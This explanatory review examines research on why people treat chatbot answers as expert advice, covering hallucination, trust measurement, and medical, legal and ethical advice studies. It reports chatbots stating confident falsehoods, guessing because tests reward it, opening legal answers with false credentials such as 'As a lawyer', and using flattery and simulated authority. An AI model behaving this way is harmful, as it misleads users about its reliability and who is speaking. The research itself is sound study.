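# Why People Treat Chatbot Answers as Expert Advice

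## What it means to trust a chatbot's answer

A chatbot is a product that uses a large language model (LLM), a system trained on large amounts of text to produce text in reply to a prompt, to answer questions. Suppose a man who takes tablets for high blood pressure hurts his back and asks a chatbot whether he can take ibuprofen. Within seconds he gets four tidy paragraphs covering the effect of ibuprofen on blood pressure, a painkiller that is usually safer for someone in his position, a dose, and the symptoms that should send him to a doctor. The reply has no author and no credentials, and nothing on the screen shows whether the dose is right. Many people now face this situation. *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (Zhou, Tu and colleagues, 2026) cites a poll in which 32% of US adults had used a general-purpose LLM for health information or advice in the past year.

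Researchers have found that people often rate, believe and act on chatbot answers much as they would an expert's, even when the answers are wrong. Other studies find that people distrust AI advice or discount it. Some of this disagreement is about the facts, and some arises because researchers use "trust" to mean several different things.

### How a chatbot produces an answer

Developers build an LLM in two stages. In pretraining, they fit the model to a very large body of text so that it assigns high probability to the kinds of word sequences people write. In post-training, they adjust the model to make its replies more useful and accurate. When someone asks a question, the model builds its reply one piece at a time, drawing each piece from those its training makes likely to follow the question and the reply so far. Some chatbots also search the web and use the results, but the basic procedure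 has no separate step that checks the finished sentence against the facts.

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) trace how invented answers arise. In May 2025 they asked a model from the company DeepSeek for Kalai's birthday and told it to respond only if it knew. In three attempts it answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but the birthday is in autumn. They also asked three popular chatbots, none of which searched the web, for the title of Kalai's doctoral dissertation. The three titles they got were plausible for a computer scientist, but all were wrong. Researchers call such plausible falsehoods hallucinations.

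Models learn spelling and grammar almost perfectly because the same patterns recur throughout the training text, but birthdays follow no pattern. If a person's birthday appears once or never, the model has little basis for picking the right date. It can still state a date fluently because the training text contains many sentences about when people were born. Kalai and colleagues derive a lower bound on such errors. They use the model to classify statements as valid or erroneous, according to whether it gives them a probability above a set threshold, and prove that its error rate when generating text is at least roughly twice its error rate as a classifier. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text occur exactly once, a model fresh from pretraining should therefore hallucinate on at least about 20% of birthdays.

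Post-training removes many of these errors but leaves others, partly because of how developers score their models. Most tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with probability *p* of being right earns *p* points on average and abstaining earns zero, so tuning a model for high scores tends to produce one that guesses. Human preferences also encourage guessing. According to *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025), the people whose judgements steer post-training often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones. Larger models do carry usable internal signals of their own uncertainty, according to research summarised in *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026), but the wording of their answers may not reflect those signals.

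For the man with the sore back, a correct dose and an invented one could read the same. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (Kim, Gal and colleagues, 2026) points out that nearly everything a current LLM produces is fluent, so fluency cannot separate good answers from bad, and that a confidently worded error gives the reader no cue to check. How often such errors occur depends on the system and the question, and users are not always sure whether they have seen one. In a survey described in *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025), 68% of participants said they had encountered a hallucination, 18% said they had not, and 14% could not tell. One participant wrote, "I haven't noticed them, but I can't rule out being affected".

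### Trust, reliance and perceived credibility

*Trust in automation*, a review by Lee and See (2004) of how people work with machines, defines trust as an attitude, the expectation that a person or machine will help someone reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and they have something to lose. Reliance is the behaviour of using or following an answer. In Lee and See's account, beliefs about a source shape trust, trust shapes the intention to rely on the source, and that intention leads to action if circumstances allow. An operator may trust an automatic controller, for example, but have no time to switch it on. Perceived credibility is narrower than trust and refers to how believable a reader finds a particular answer. A reader can judge this without having a view of the source.

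A person can trust a chatbot, rely on its answer, or find the answer credible without doing the other two. A woman who thinks highly of her chatbot on medical matters may get an answer that contradicts the leaflet in her medicine packet. She neither believes the answer nor follows it, but she still trusts the chatbot because her general opinion of it hasn't changed. A clerk ten minutes from a deadline may paste in a summary he suspects is wrong, from a chatbot he considers unreliable, because his manager wants something on the page. He relies on the chatbot without trusting it or finding its answer credible. Someone who comes across an unsigned paragraph about ibuprofen may find it credible without knowing who or what wrote it, and without having any reason to act on it.

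*An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, 1995) describes a counterpart to the clerk, an employee who appears to trust a colleague only because a powerful manager would punish any betrayal.

The same separation appears in experiments. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, gave people advice on reasoning questions, either through a conversation with an LLM or as a single line stating the LLM's answer. Among people whose advisor had been right in every earlier round, and who had learned the correct answer after each, 67% switched to the LLM's position after a conversation, compared with 25% after a single line. Yet participants in that experiment rated the conversational advisor as *more* likely to be mistaken. Zhou and colleagues found a different separation among 500 people. Detailed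 warnings about the risks of LLMs lowered trust by a little under half a standard deviation but did not make people more confident about when to rely on the answers.

Much of the literature conflates trust with reliance. For example, *What Shapes User Trust in ChatGPT?* (Bouyzourn and Birch, 2025) defines trust as a kind of reliance, but measures it by asking students to rate their trust from 1 to 5.

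### What makes a source worth trusting

Mayer and colleagues reviewed decades of work on why people trust one another and reduced the reasons to three qualities that people perceive in those they trust. Ability is skill in the matter at hand. Benevolence is wanting to do the truster good, apart from any profit motive. Integrity is adherence to principles the truster finds acceptable. (They note that Aristotle's *Rhetoric* has a similar list: intelligence, goodwill and character.) Someone can have some of these qualities without the others. A senior colleague may be brilliant and honest but have no particular attachment to a junior who wants a mentor, and a devoted mentor who lacks ability can do real damage. Ability is also specific to a domain, so people may trust someone's technical analysis but not trust them to handle an important customer.

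Patients can rely on a doctor's training, licensing and professional duties before the doctor has said anything. Chatbots fit the scheme less easily, because Mayer and colleagues restrict their definition to parties that people perceive as having a will of their own, and it is debatable whether a chatbot qualifies. Lee and See adapt the scheme for machines. They replace ability with performance (how well the system does the task), integrity with process (whether its way of working suits the situation), and benevolence with purpose (what its designers built it for). Gulati and Oliver (2026), in *Why do we Trust Chatbots?*, worry most about purpose. They suggest that users should think of a chatbot as a highly skilled salesperson whose objectives the deploying company has set. This is an argument rather than a finding, but users can't tell from the text of a reply what those objectives are.

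Lee and See advise that trust should match what a system can do. Trust that exceeds the system's capability is over-trust, and trust that falls short of it is distrust. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* over-trusted an automated navigation system and did not intervene when it malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Some paper-mill operators distrusted automatic controllers and, by rejecting them, lost some of their potential benefits.

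Lee and See use "calibration" to mean the match between trust and capability. Researchers who study confidence use the word more narrowly, for the match between how confident someone is in a set of answers and how many of them are correct. Even perfect calibration in this narrower sense can be of limited use. If a chatbot is right 80% of the time and a user has 80% confidence in every answer, her confidence is accurate overall, but it can't help her decide whether to accept a particular answer, because she is as confident in the wrong answers as in the right ones. She lacks discrimination, the ability to give correct answers more confidence than incorrect ones.

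### How researchers measure trust

The simplest way to measure trust in chatbots is to ask people to rate it. *Large Language Models in the UK* (Enock and Margetts, 2026) reports a December 2025 survey in which 2,002 adults rated how far they trusted six sources of information, on a four-point scale from "not at all" to "very much". Between 63% and 70% trusted LLMs at least somewhat on health, legal matters, elections, climate change and public services, compared with 38% on personal relationships. On most topics, people trusted experts, online search, and friends and family more than they trusted LLMs. The ratings may lean towards those of LLM users, because 93% of the sample, which came from an online panel, had used an LLM, compared with 58% of the UK public in a 2026 Ipsos poll that the paper cites.

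Longer questionnaires cover the components of trustworthiness. Participants in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) rated whether an AI system was competent, whether it was honest, and whether its developers had good intentions. Other studies use the Short Trust in Automation Scale. In the version printed in *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026), users rate three statements on a seven-point scale: that they could trust the tool, that they were confident in it, and that it was reliable. According to *Beyond AI Literacy* (2026), scores on the short scale respond to changes in a system's trustworthiness and predict people's intention to rely on it, but a high or low score cannot by itself show good judgement.

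Researchers can also ask people to rate individual answers. This gets closer to perceived credibility, but a high score for accuracy may partly reflect how well the answer is written. In *Plausibility as Failure*, Oliveira, Zagalo and colleagues (2025) had evaluators score LLM answers on separate criteria over three rounds. The evaluators often confused correctness with relevance, consistency and other qualities, and accepted some wrong but well-formed answers as credible.

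When people estimate the probability that a chatbot's answers are correct, researchers can compare their estimates with how often the answers are correct. If people are on average 85% sure of a set of answers and 60% of those answers are correct, they overestimate accuracy by 25 percentage points. Researchers can't make this comparison with a rating of "somewhat" on a four-point scale, because it doesn't correspond to a particular level of accuracy.

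Jones and colleagues combine such estimates with a measure of reliance. Their participants answered 30 two-choice questions on science, logic and probability and rated their confidence in each answer from 0% to 100%. They then discussed five of the questions with an advisor, for up to five minutes each, and answered again. The researchers recorded whether each participant's final answer matched the advisor's and how far their confidence moved towards it. Their main comparisons use cases where the participant and advisor initially disagreed, because keeping an answer they already shared doesn't show reliance. The method measures what people do as well as what they report, but a physics puzzle carries none of the risk of a medical decision.

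Outside the laboratory, researchers can look for signs that users check answers. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (Biswas and Lin, 2026) used an LLM to classify 489,283 user replies in real chatbot conversations. When users were responding to a checkable claim or recommendation, 28.7% of replies asked for support or disputed the answer. The other 71.3% did neither, but that group includes anyone who checked elsewhere without mentioning it. Users also had little to inspect, since only 1.33% of the answers in these records contained a web address, though the exported records omit some sources that appeared on screen.

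### Named and hidden sources

What a study measures depends on whether participants know where an answer came from. Suppose researchers show the ibuprofen answer to one group without a label and to another with the label "written by an AI chatbot". The first group's ratings reflect the text and any guesses about who wrote it. The second group's ratings also reflect what people believe about chatbots, so the difference between the groups is the effect of the label. Enock and Margetts named the source but showed no answer, so their figures measure the reputation of chatbots, not the impression that any reply makes. People might well rate unlabelled chatbot answers above a doctor's and still tell a pollster that they trust doctors more.

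People may recognize an LLM even when it isn't labeled as one. In their fourth experiment, Jones and colleagues paired people with either an LLM or another participant and called both simply "an advisor". People ended up agreeing with the LLM 83% of the time and with the human 65% of the time. But 94% of those who had talked to the LLM correctly judged that it was one, so the difference may reflect their beliefs about AI as well as the conversations themselves. The LLM's messages were about four times as long as a person's and arrived at similar intervals, which may have given it away. Only nine people took the LLM for a human, too few to show whether that belief made any difference.

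### The claim and its parts

Three separate claims make up the idea that users treat a chatbot's answers as they would a trustworthy expert's. Each needs its own kind of evidence.

One meaning of trust is that users judge the answers highly. Credibility ratings and measures of reliance provide direct evidence about this, preferably with a comparison to answers from another source, such as doctors or other laypeople.

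People treat a chatbot as an epistemic authority when they accept its answer because they think its expertise makes it more likely to be right on the question than they are alone. High ratings do not establish that people do this. A man with a sore back might accept a chatbot's answer because it reads well, because he generally believes what he is told, or because he wants to stop thinking about the problem. Bouyzourn and Birch found that perceived expertise was among the strongest predictors of trust in a survey of 115 students, two-thirds of them in computer science. But the data are correlational, and students who already trusted ChatGPT may have credited it with expertise for that reason. Experiments that vary the apparent expertise of the source and leave the answer unchanged would provide better evidence.

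The remaining claim is that people trust chatbots more than the accuracy of the answers warrants. Gulati and Oliver argue that this trust often comes from conversational form rather than demonstrated reliability. They may be right, but trust can rest on poor grounds and still be at about the right level. If a user believes a chatbot because it writes well, and it is right 95% of the time on the questions she asks, she will sometimes accept a wrong answer without having trusted it too much overall. To show over-trust, researchers need to compare people's confidence or reliance with the accuracy of the answers on the kind of question they asked. To show that the trust did harm, they also need to know what people would have done without the chatbot.

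## How an answer comes to be judged as an expert's

People may trust chatbots partly because they think chatbots know more than they themselves do. A patient who can't read an X-ray accepts the radiologist's reading, usually with good reason, and he may accept a chatbot's answer in the same way. But most experiments that compare chatbots with professionals measure only how good the text seems, though a few also vary what readers know about its author.

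### Expertise and epistemic authority

In *Epistemic Deference to AI*, Lange (2025) distinguishes expertise from epistemic authority. Following the philosopher Alvin Goldman, Lange defines an expert as someone who knows a subject better than most people in the community. Authority is relative to a particular person. A second-year medical student is not an expert, but she can be an authority on blood pressure for her uncle, though not for her professor. Lange also adopts a fuller definition of authority from the philosopher Christoph Jäger. The authority must be in a much better position to know than the other person and be able and willing to help, and the other person must correctly believe this. Chatbot users can believe this of a chatbot even if it is false.

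Baril's review of the philosopher Linda Zagzebski's 2012 book, *Epistemic Authority*, sets out the book's demanding view of what it is to believe something on authority. Suppose the man with the sore back thinks ibuprofen is safe for him because shops sell it without a prescription and his brother takes it, but his doctor tells him to avoid it. On Zagzebski's view, the doctor's word replaces his reasons, so he shouldn't weigh it against them. He would have had just as much reason to believe her if she had said the opposite. He is justified in believing her because he has carefully judged that beliefs he takes from her will survive his later reflection better than beliefs he works out alone.

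The main argument for this view is about track records. Suppose the doctor is right on 90% of yes-or-no questions of this kind, the patient is right on 60%, and their errors are independent. They will disagree on 42% of questions, and the doctor will be right in six out of seven of those. If the patient sometimes follows his own reasoning instead of hers, he will be right less often on average than if he always deferred, unless he has some way to spot when she is wrong.

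Other philosophers think the view goes too far. *Epistemic Authority, Preemptive Reasons, and Understanding* (2015) objects to making people discard all their earlier reasons. Lange has a more practical worry about AI, that a user may know something the system didn't take into account. Lange proposes instead that people treat an AI system's answer as a weighty reason to add to their own. They would defer by default, but not when the question lies outside the area where the system has proved reliable, the system makes systematic errors, a comparable authority disagrees, or they have relevant information the system probably missed.

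The dispute is about whether people should replace their own reasons with an expert's judgment or add that judgment to them, but it also affects how to interpret experiments. The two approaches lead to different beliefs only when people already have reasons of their own. Lay readers of medical or legal advice often have none, so their acceptance of an answer is consistent with either approach.

People also rely on calculators, maps and clocks, usually without thinking of them as experts. Lack, Tikhomirov and colleagues (2026) argue in *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* that such tools have no expertise, judgement or responsibility, and that people trust them because of their design and past experience with them. The owner of a washing machine that always underestimates how long it will take soon learns to ignore the estimate. Zagzebski, by contrast, counts even thermometers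 and GPS systems as authorities, since people let them stand in for their own judgement. But she treats believing what someone *tells* us as a richer case, because it requires trusting the speaker's sincerity as well as their accuracy.

On either account, someone who uses a calculator commits herself to very little. A calculator only does arithmetic, so its success at long division gives her no reason to consult it about her lease. She trusts a solicitor, by contrast, to answer questions she hadn't foreseen and to notice which facts of her case matter. A chatbot answers at least as wide a range of questions as an expert, in the sentences an expert would use. Whether it could be a real authority depends on the definition. Lange notes that some accounts require an authority to have beliefs and give reasons for them, while others require only superior reliability, which some AI systems may have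 on some tasks.

### Doctors and GPT-3 on the same medical questions

In *People over trust AI-generated medical responses* (2024, published in *NEJM AI* in 2025), Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues tested how lay readers judge medical answers from doctors and from AI. They took 150 questions, with doctors' replies, from HealthTap, a website where registered physicians answer the public. They had GPT-3, an OpenAI model that newer ones had already surpassed, answer the same questions. One person asked whether lung reduction surgery would fix subcutaneous emphysema, which is air trapped under the skin. The doctor said no and explained that the usual cause is a collapsed lung, which needs a drainage tube. GPT-3 replied that the surgery might help but was not guaranteed to.

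Four physicians graded the accuracy of each GPT-3 answer as "yes", "maybe" or "no". An answer counted as accurate if no physician graded it "no" and at most two graded it "maybe", and 56% met that standard. Shekar and colleagues then selected 30 accurate GPT-3 answers, 30 inaccurate ones and 30 by doctors. They recruited about 100 people online for each of three experiments. Each participant read ten question-and-answer pairs drawn at random from the 90.

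In one experiment, participants guessed whether a doctor or an AI had written each answer. They were right 50% of the time for doctors' answers, 53% for accurate AI answers and 50% for inaccurate ones, about the rate expected by chance. They were fairly confident in their guesses, at almost 4 on a five-point scale, and no less confident when they were wrong.

In the main experiment, participants rated the answers without being told their source. On a five-point scale of trustworthiness, accurate AI answers averaged 4.26, inaccurate AI answers 4.06 and doctors' answers 3.85. Participants called 95% of the accurate AI answers valid, compared with 87% of the inaccurate ones and 81% of the doctors'. Completeness ratings followed the same order. So did participants' stated intention to follow the advice (4.00, 3.85 and 3.68), though the differences in intention were not statistically significant.

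In the remaining experiment, Shekar and colleagues told each participant, at random, that all the answers came from a doctor, AI, or a doctor assisted by AI. The table compares the average trustworthiness ratings with those from the unlabelled experiment.

| Actual source | No label | "Doctor" | "AI" | "Doctor assisted by AI" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, graded accurate | 4.26 | 4.55 | 4.10 | 4.10 |
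| GPT-3, graded inaccurate | 4.06 | 4.09 | 3.93 | 4.01 |
| Doctors | 3.85 | 4.15 | 3.87 | 3.75 |

Labeling accurate AI answers "doctor" instead of "AI" raised trust in them by almost half a point, but made no reliable difference for inaccurate ones. For answers written by doctors, trust differed significantly only between the labels "doctor" and "doctor assisted by AI". No label significantly changed people's intention to follow the advice.

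Shekar and colleagues also had physicians rate the doctors' and AI answers for accuracy. Three physicians rated each answer, and their combined scores could range from 3 to 9. Physicians who knew the source gave doctors' answers an average of 8.12 and AI answers 7.00. Those who did not know the source gave them 8.24 and 8.11, a difference that was not significant.

### What the readers were trusting

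The main experiment did not identify the source of the answers, so its ratings measure how credible they seemed, not deference to a chatbot. The question about following the advice asked participants to imagine that they were asking their own doctor, so it measures how willing people are to follow such advice when they picture a doctor giving it.

The labelled experiment is closer to real use, where people know they are talking to a chatbot. Among the correctly labelled answers in the table, the AI's advantage disappears. Doctors' answers labelled "doctor" averaged 4.15, accurate AI answers labelled "AI" 4.10, and inaccurate AI answers labelled "AI" 3.93. Shekar and colleagues report no test of these differences, which are small and come from separate groups of people. Still, they suggest that readers rated an answer higher for knowing it came from a doctor, while the AI's ratings depended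 mainly on the text itself.

The doctors' answers were also easy to beat. HealthTap replies are brief, and some read like hurried notes, with misspellings and missing words. Length does not explain the result, because the doctors' answers averaged 47 words, while GPT-3's averaged 44 when accurate and 40 when inaccurate. But readers found the doctors' answers harder to understand, rating their own understanding at 3.97 out of 5, compared with 4.58 and 4.48 for the AI answers. Unlike in a consulting room, readers could not ask what the doctor meant, and the doctor could not ask about symptoms.

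In the experiment, people trusted inaccurate AI answers about as much as doctors' answers. The difference was not significant (*p* = 0.16), but the data are compatible with a moderate difference as well as with none. To show that trust was equal, researchers would have to decide in advance how small a difference is negligible and then show that all the plausible values fall within that range. The difference between accurate and inaccurate AI answers was also not significant (*p* = 0.16), but readers may have noticed some difference in quality that was too small for this experiment to detect reliably.

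The "inaccurate" category was also broad. It included answers that received one "yes" and three "maybes", and the physicians' instructions defined "maybe" as debatable or very dependent on the situation. These physicians also knew that they were grading AI. Other physicians, who did not know, gave the same 150 GPT-3 answers an average of 8.11 out of 9, with a standard deviation of 0.96. Given those figures, at most about one answer in six can have scored 6 or below, the cut-off for low accuracy when three physicians graded. The original graders had put 44% of the answers in that category. Knowing the source may have made them harsher, or they may simply have had different standards from the blind graders. Either way, some of the answers that readers "wrongly" trusted may have been acceptable.

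Even physicians who graded the answers blind rated the AI's slightly lower than the doctors' on both accuracy and completeness. The physicians' scores do not support the claim in MIT Media Lab's project summary, *People Overtrust AI-Generated Medical Advice despite Low Accuracy*, that both experts and lay readers found the AI answers more thorough and accurate.

With these corrections, the study still shows that lay readers found GPT-3's short medical answers at least as credible as doctors' answers on a forum and could not tell the two apart. It gives little evidence that the readers regarded the AI as an expert.

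### Legal advice

Schneiders, Hyde and colleagues (2024) ran a similar comparison in law in *Objection Overruled!*, using a newer model and testing disclosure more directly. They wrote 18 questions on UK traffic, planning and property law, based on real ones from an online forum. Three lawyers and ChatGPT-4o answered them. In the first experiment, 100 people read nine answers from each source and rated, from 1 to 9, whether they would feel confident acting on the advice. Half of them saw the source of each answer.

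Participants who did not know the source preferred the LLM's advice, rating it 7.23 against 6.74 for the lawyers'. A second experiment with 78 people found the same preference, with ratings of 7.08 and 6.82. Participants who knew the source rated the two about equally, at 7.42 for the LLM and 7.30 for the lawyers, a difference that was not significant. The lawyers' ratings were higher when the source was named, and the LLM's were no lower. This resembles the effect of the word "doctor" in Shekar and colleagues' study, though the statistical evidence that disclosure changed the preference was weak.

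A third group of 110 people tried to tell lawyers' answers from LLM answers and did slightly better than chance. Given one of each, they would rate the lawyer's answer as more likely to come from a lawyer 59% of the time. So participants in the other experiments, who preferred the LLM's advice, may sometimes have suspected that an LLM wrote it.

Three of the LLM's 18 answers, however, opened with a false credential, such as "As a lawyer" or "As your legal advisor". Schneiders and colleagues removed these phrases for the source-guessing experiment but had left them in for the other two, so a few answers in the "unknown source" condition were presented as a professional's. The effect on the averages was probably limited. People can spot such claims when they are looking for them. In *The Siren Song of LLMs* (Shi, Xiao and colleagues, 2025), 34 participants compared manipulative chatbot replies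 with neutral ones. They readily objected to simulated authority but often missed or excused politeness, flattery and long-windedness.

The legal study also makes it harder to attribute the preference to plain language. The LLM's answers were shorter than the lawyers' (124 words against 170) but scored as harder to read on a standard readability measure. Schneiders and colleagues suggest that readers may have mistaken complexity for quality, but did not test this.

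The study also did not check whether the advice was correct, so it does not show whether people would be better off following the answers they preferred. This matters because the answers sometimes conflicted. One question concerned a metal fence that the council had rejected. The LLM advised complying with the council. The lawyer said that a fence within certain height limits needs no planning permission and that the limits do not cover material or colour, except in places such as conservation areas. A lay reader has no obvious way to tell which answer to follow.

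### Ethical advice

Ethical questions often have no agreed answer, so researchers have compared chatbots with a recognised authority. Kwame Anthony Appiah is a philosopher at New York University who answers readers' dilemmas in the *New York Times* column "The Ethicist". Scientific American's *AI Chatbots Seem as Ethical as a New York Times Advice Columnist* describes a 2024 preprint by Danica Dillion and colleagues in which 900 people rated advice from Appiah and from GPT-4o. The raters judged GPT-4o's advice more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct.

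The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-4o outperforms human experts in moral reasoning, study finds* adds that the advice covered 50 dilemmas and that GPT-4o's and Appiah's answers did not differ on nuance. In an earlier part, 501 US adults compared moral explanations from GPT-3.5 with those from other members of the public and preferred the LLM's by small margins. In both parts, participants often recognised the AI's text, although nobody had told them that any of it was AI-written. GPT-4o also used more moral and positive language than Appiah, which may explain some of its advantage.

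Dillion and colleagues conclude that LLMs have in some respects reached human expertise in moral reasoning. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus objected in Scientific American that ratings from people reading quickly are a poor test of an answer that a philosopher has thought about at length. A reader might reject Appiah's advice because it is unwelcome or takes effort to follow. Maier, whose team found that LLMs favour inaction in moral dilemmas more strongly than people do, similarly told PsyPost that advice can seem compelling without being sound. These objections apply to the claim that the LLM *is* a moral expert, not to the finding that people rate its advice as highly as an expert's.

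Marcus's objection has less force when the raters know the field. In *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice*, Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch (2026) recruited clergy and academics who work on ethics, along with business students and members of the public. They used 20 of Appiah's columns published after GPT-4's release, and gave the LLM one of his replies to imitate so that differences in style would matter less. Some raters scored the usefulness of single answers from 1 to 7 without knowing the source. The LLM's answers averaged 0.11 points higher than Appiah's, with a plausible range from 0.26 points in his favour to 0.48 in the LLM's. This range is better evidence of near-equality than a non-significant result alone, because it shows how large Appiah's advantage could plausibly be.

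When other raters chose between the two answers, members of the public picked the LLM's 60% of the time, the business students picked it 51% of the time, and the ethics panel 56%. The panel's figure is very uncertain because only 11 of its 17 respondents made these choices.

Meincke and colleagues then divided 642 people into three groups to separate the reputation of AI from the quality of its text. The first group saw only the dilemmas and said whom they would rather ask, choosing a human expert over an AI such as ChatGPT 73% of the time. The second group read both answers with their sources named and preferred the human's 53% of the time. The third group read the same answers without the sources named and preferred the human's 46% of the time.

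Most of the change came with reading the answers, and a smaller part with hiding the names. Part of the larger change may be due to the different questions, since the first group said whom they would like advice *from* and the others said which advice was more useful. Even so, these results don't fit easily with the idea that people start out regarding a chatbot as a moral authority. Before they saw any advice, most people wanted it from a person, and many came to prefer the chatbot's only after reading it.

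Earlier studies found the same preference for the LLM's text. Howe, Fay and colleagues (2023), in *ChatGPT's advice is perceived as better than that of professional advice columnists*, showed 404 people a question from an advice column with replies from the columnist and from ChatGPT, and people judged ChatGPT's reply more balanced, complete and empathetic. Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues (2024), in *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test*, found that 299 US adults rated GPT-4's moral evaluations higher than those written by humans. But as *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs* points out in a reply, undergraduates wrote the human evaluations, so the result doesn't show how GPT-4 compares with experts.

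Readers may also judge who wrote an answer by how good it is. In *Artificial intelligence vs. human expert* (2025), clinicians rated GPT-4's and psychology experts' replies to letters in a Swedish newspaper. They couldn't tell which were which, but they gave higher marks for scientific quality and empathy to replies they believed an expert had written. The study presents this as a bias towards experts, but clinicians who thought a reply was good could equally have concluded that an expert wrote it. By the same reasoning, chatbot users, who already know the source, would conclude that the chatbot has expertise.

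All these comparisons tested models from 2024 or earlier, including Meincke and colleagues' study, which appeared in March 2026 but used GPT-4. If newer models give more accurate advice, the same ratings would reflect less over-trust.

### From one good answer to general competence

Someone who asks a chatbot about ibuprofen and gets a good answer may ask it next about his daughter's rash, and then about his tenancy. Each time, he has to use the answers he has already seen to estimate how good the next one will be. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan studied this kind of inference in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (2024). They asked people how likely an unnamed LLM was to answer a question correctly, showed them how it had answered a different question, and let them revise their estimate. They collected 18,972 such judgements, on questions from 79 tasks that included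 mathematics, law, literature and logical puzzles.

For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, seeing how an LLM answered one did not change people's estimate of how well it would answer the other. A correct answer about a television sitcom, for example, was unlikely to affect what they expected of the LLM's arithmetic. People did generalise between questions that seemed related, and wrong answers affected them more than right ones. In a statistical model that Vafa and colleagues fitted to the judgements, the average chance that a person would revise an estimate was 46% after a wrong answer and 32% after a right one.

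These habits are sensible, but they can mislead. In three cases, people who saw Llama-2 70B, a model from Meta, answer one question correctly became more confident that it would get another right, and it then got that one wrong. It worked out an economic quantity correctly but failed at basic arithmetic. It kept track of which footballer was playing in which position, then got a nearly identical puzzle wrong. It answered a question about Hume's moral philosophy but failed to say which of two actions was clearly wrong.

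Such mistakes can make a more capable LLM less useful. Vafa and colleagues imagine one LLM that can do only arithmetic and another that can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus but not single-variable calculus. A user who sees that the first is limited will give it only arithmetic, and it will always be right. A user who sees the second solve multivariable problems will assume it can also solve single-variable ones, which are easier. If she gives it equal numbers of all three types, it will get a third of them wrong.

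Vafa and colleagues looked for this effect in eight real models by comparing the models' answers with people's estimated expectations. A model scored well if people were confident when it was right and doubtful when it was wrong. GPT-4 scored best for a user willing to rely on an LLM that is more likely right than wrong, but worst for a user who demands 99% confidence, at 0.379 compared with 0.392 for Alpaca, a much weaker model. They conclude that larger models can induce false confidence.

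The evidence for that conclusion is thin. The gap at the 99% threshold is tiny, and GPT-4 still came first at 90%. The expectations came from the statistical model, each based on a single earlier answer. A more striking result is that, for all eight LLMs, people's average confidence in answers that turned out to be wrong was a little over 60%. This follows from the scores near 0.38 at the 99% threshold, where the score depends almost entirely on how much people doubt such answers.

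Inferring broad expertise from one good answer works better with human experts than with chatbots, because a person's abilities within a field tend to go together. Almost everyone who can do multivariable calculus learned single-variable calculus first. A doctor who explains one drug interaction well has probably studied many others, and her licence shows that she passed examinations across the whole field.

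Suppose a source is right 80% of the time on each of two related questions. If its abilities are closely linked, it might get both right 76% of the time. One right answer then raises the chance that the other is right to 95%, and one wrong answer lowers it to 20%. If success on one question is unrelated to success on the other, the chance stays at 80% either way. Someone who wrongly assumes the abilities are linked will, after seeing one right answer, be 95% sure of another that has an 80% chance of being right.

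LLMs probably fall somewhere between these two patterns. They do not learn subjects in the order of a syllabus, and their accuracy on a fact can depend on how often it appeared in the training text, as Kalai and colleagues showed for birthdays. A chatbot may therefore explain correctly how ibuprofen affects blood pressure and then invent a detail about a rarer drug. A doctor can make the same mistake, but she is more likely to know that the drug is unfamiliar and look it up. Lack and colleagues call inferring broad competence from narrow performance a "fallacy of composition". They argue that people are more likely to make this inference when a system seems to have a mind and superior knowledge, but they did not test this.

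Users would learn where a chatbot fails if they found out about each failure, as the owner of the washing machine does. In Vafa and colleagues' study, participants judged questions with known answers, and errors changed their expectations more than successes did. Someone who asks a chatbot about an unfamiliar subject may not recognise an error. If they don't, they will count the wrong answer as another success and trust the next one more.

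## Trust given by default

A person can accept a chatbot's answer without forming any view of its expertise. A man with a sore back may read the recommended dose and take it, much as he would believe a stranger who told him the time. People often call this implicit trust, but the phrase has three meanings, and the evidence is stronger for some than for others.

### Three meanings of implicit trust

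Default trust is accepting what one is told unless something prompts doubt. People who trust a chatbot this way don't decide to trust it, because the question never occurs to them. This makes default trust hard to observe, since asking people whether they trusted an answer prompts them to consider the question.

"Implicit trust" can also mean trust that people act on but don't express. Someone might tell a pollster that chatbots are unreliable and follow a chatbot's advice the same evening. In the experiment by Jones and colleagues, conversation made people more likely to adopt an LLM's position, yet they also rated it more likely to be mistaken. This gap between words and behaviour doesn't establish default trust, though, because people may have thought hard during the conversation.

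Psychologists also study implicit attitudes, which they infer from indirect measures such as reaction times. In the Implicit Association Test, people sort words into categories by pressing one of two keys. If they sort faster when "AI" shares a key with "reliable" than when it shares one with "unreliable", psychologists infer that they associate AI with reliability. Before ChatGPT's release, researchers used the test to compare attitudes to AI in general with attitudes to services run by people, but there appears to be no published test of this kind on trust in LLM answers. Even a clear result would not show whether people believe the answers, because someone can associate dentists with pain and still take a dentist's advice.

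For LLMs, the best evidence concerns the gap between what people say and what they do. The evidence that people trust LLMs by default is indirect and depends partly on theories that philosophers and psychologists developed for conversations between people.

### Theories of default acceptance

In *An Inquiry into the Human Mind* (1764), the Scottish philosopher Thomas Reid proposed that people are born with a tendency to speak the truth, which he called the principle of veracity, and "a disposition to confide in the veracity of others", which he called the principle of credulity. He argued that if people learned to trust from experience, small children would trust least and adults most. Instead, he observed, children believe almost anything and become more careful as they encounter lies. The principle of credulity depends on the principle of veracity, because believing what one hears is a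 good policy only when speakers mostly tell the truth. A chatbot has no inclination to honesty of the kind Reid had in mind, so default trust in its answers needs some other justification, such as a good record of accuracy.

In *Logic and Conversation* (1975), the British philosopher Paul Grice argued that hearers work out what speakers mean by assuming that the speakers are cooperating. The paper is more about understanding than belief. Under Grice's maxim of quality, speakers should not say what they believe to be false or lack adequate evidence for. In one of his examples, someone planning a trip through France asks where a friend lives and is told, "Somewhere in the South of France." The traveller needs a more exact answer, but he can assume that the speaker would have named the town if she knew it, so he concludes that she doesn't.

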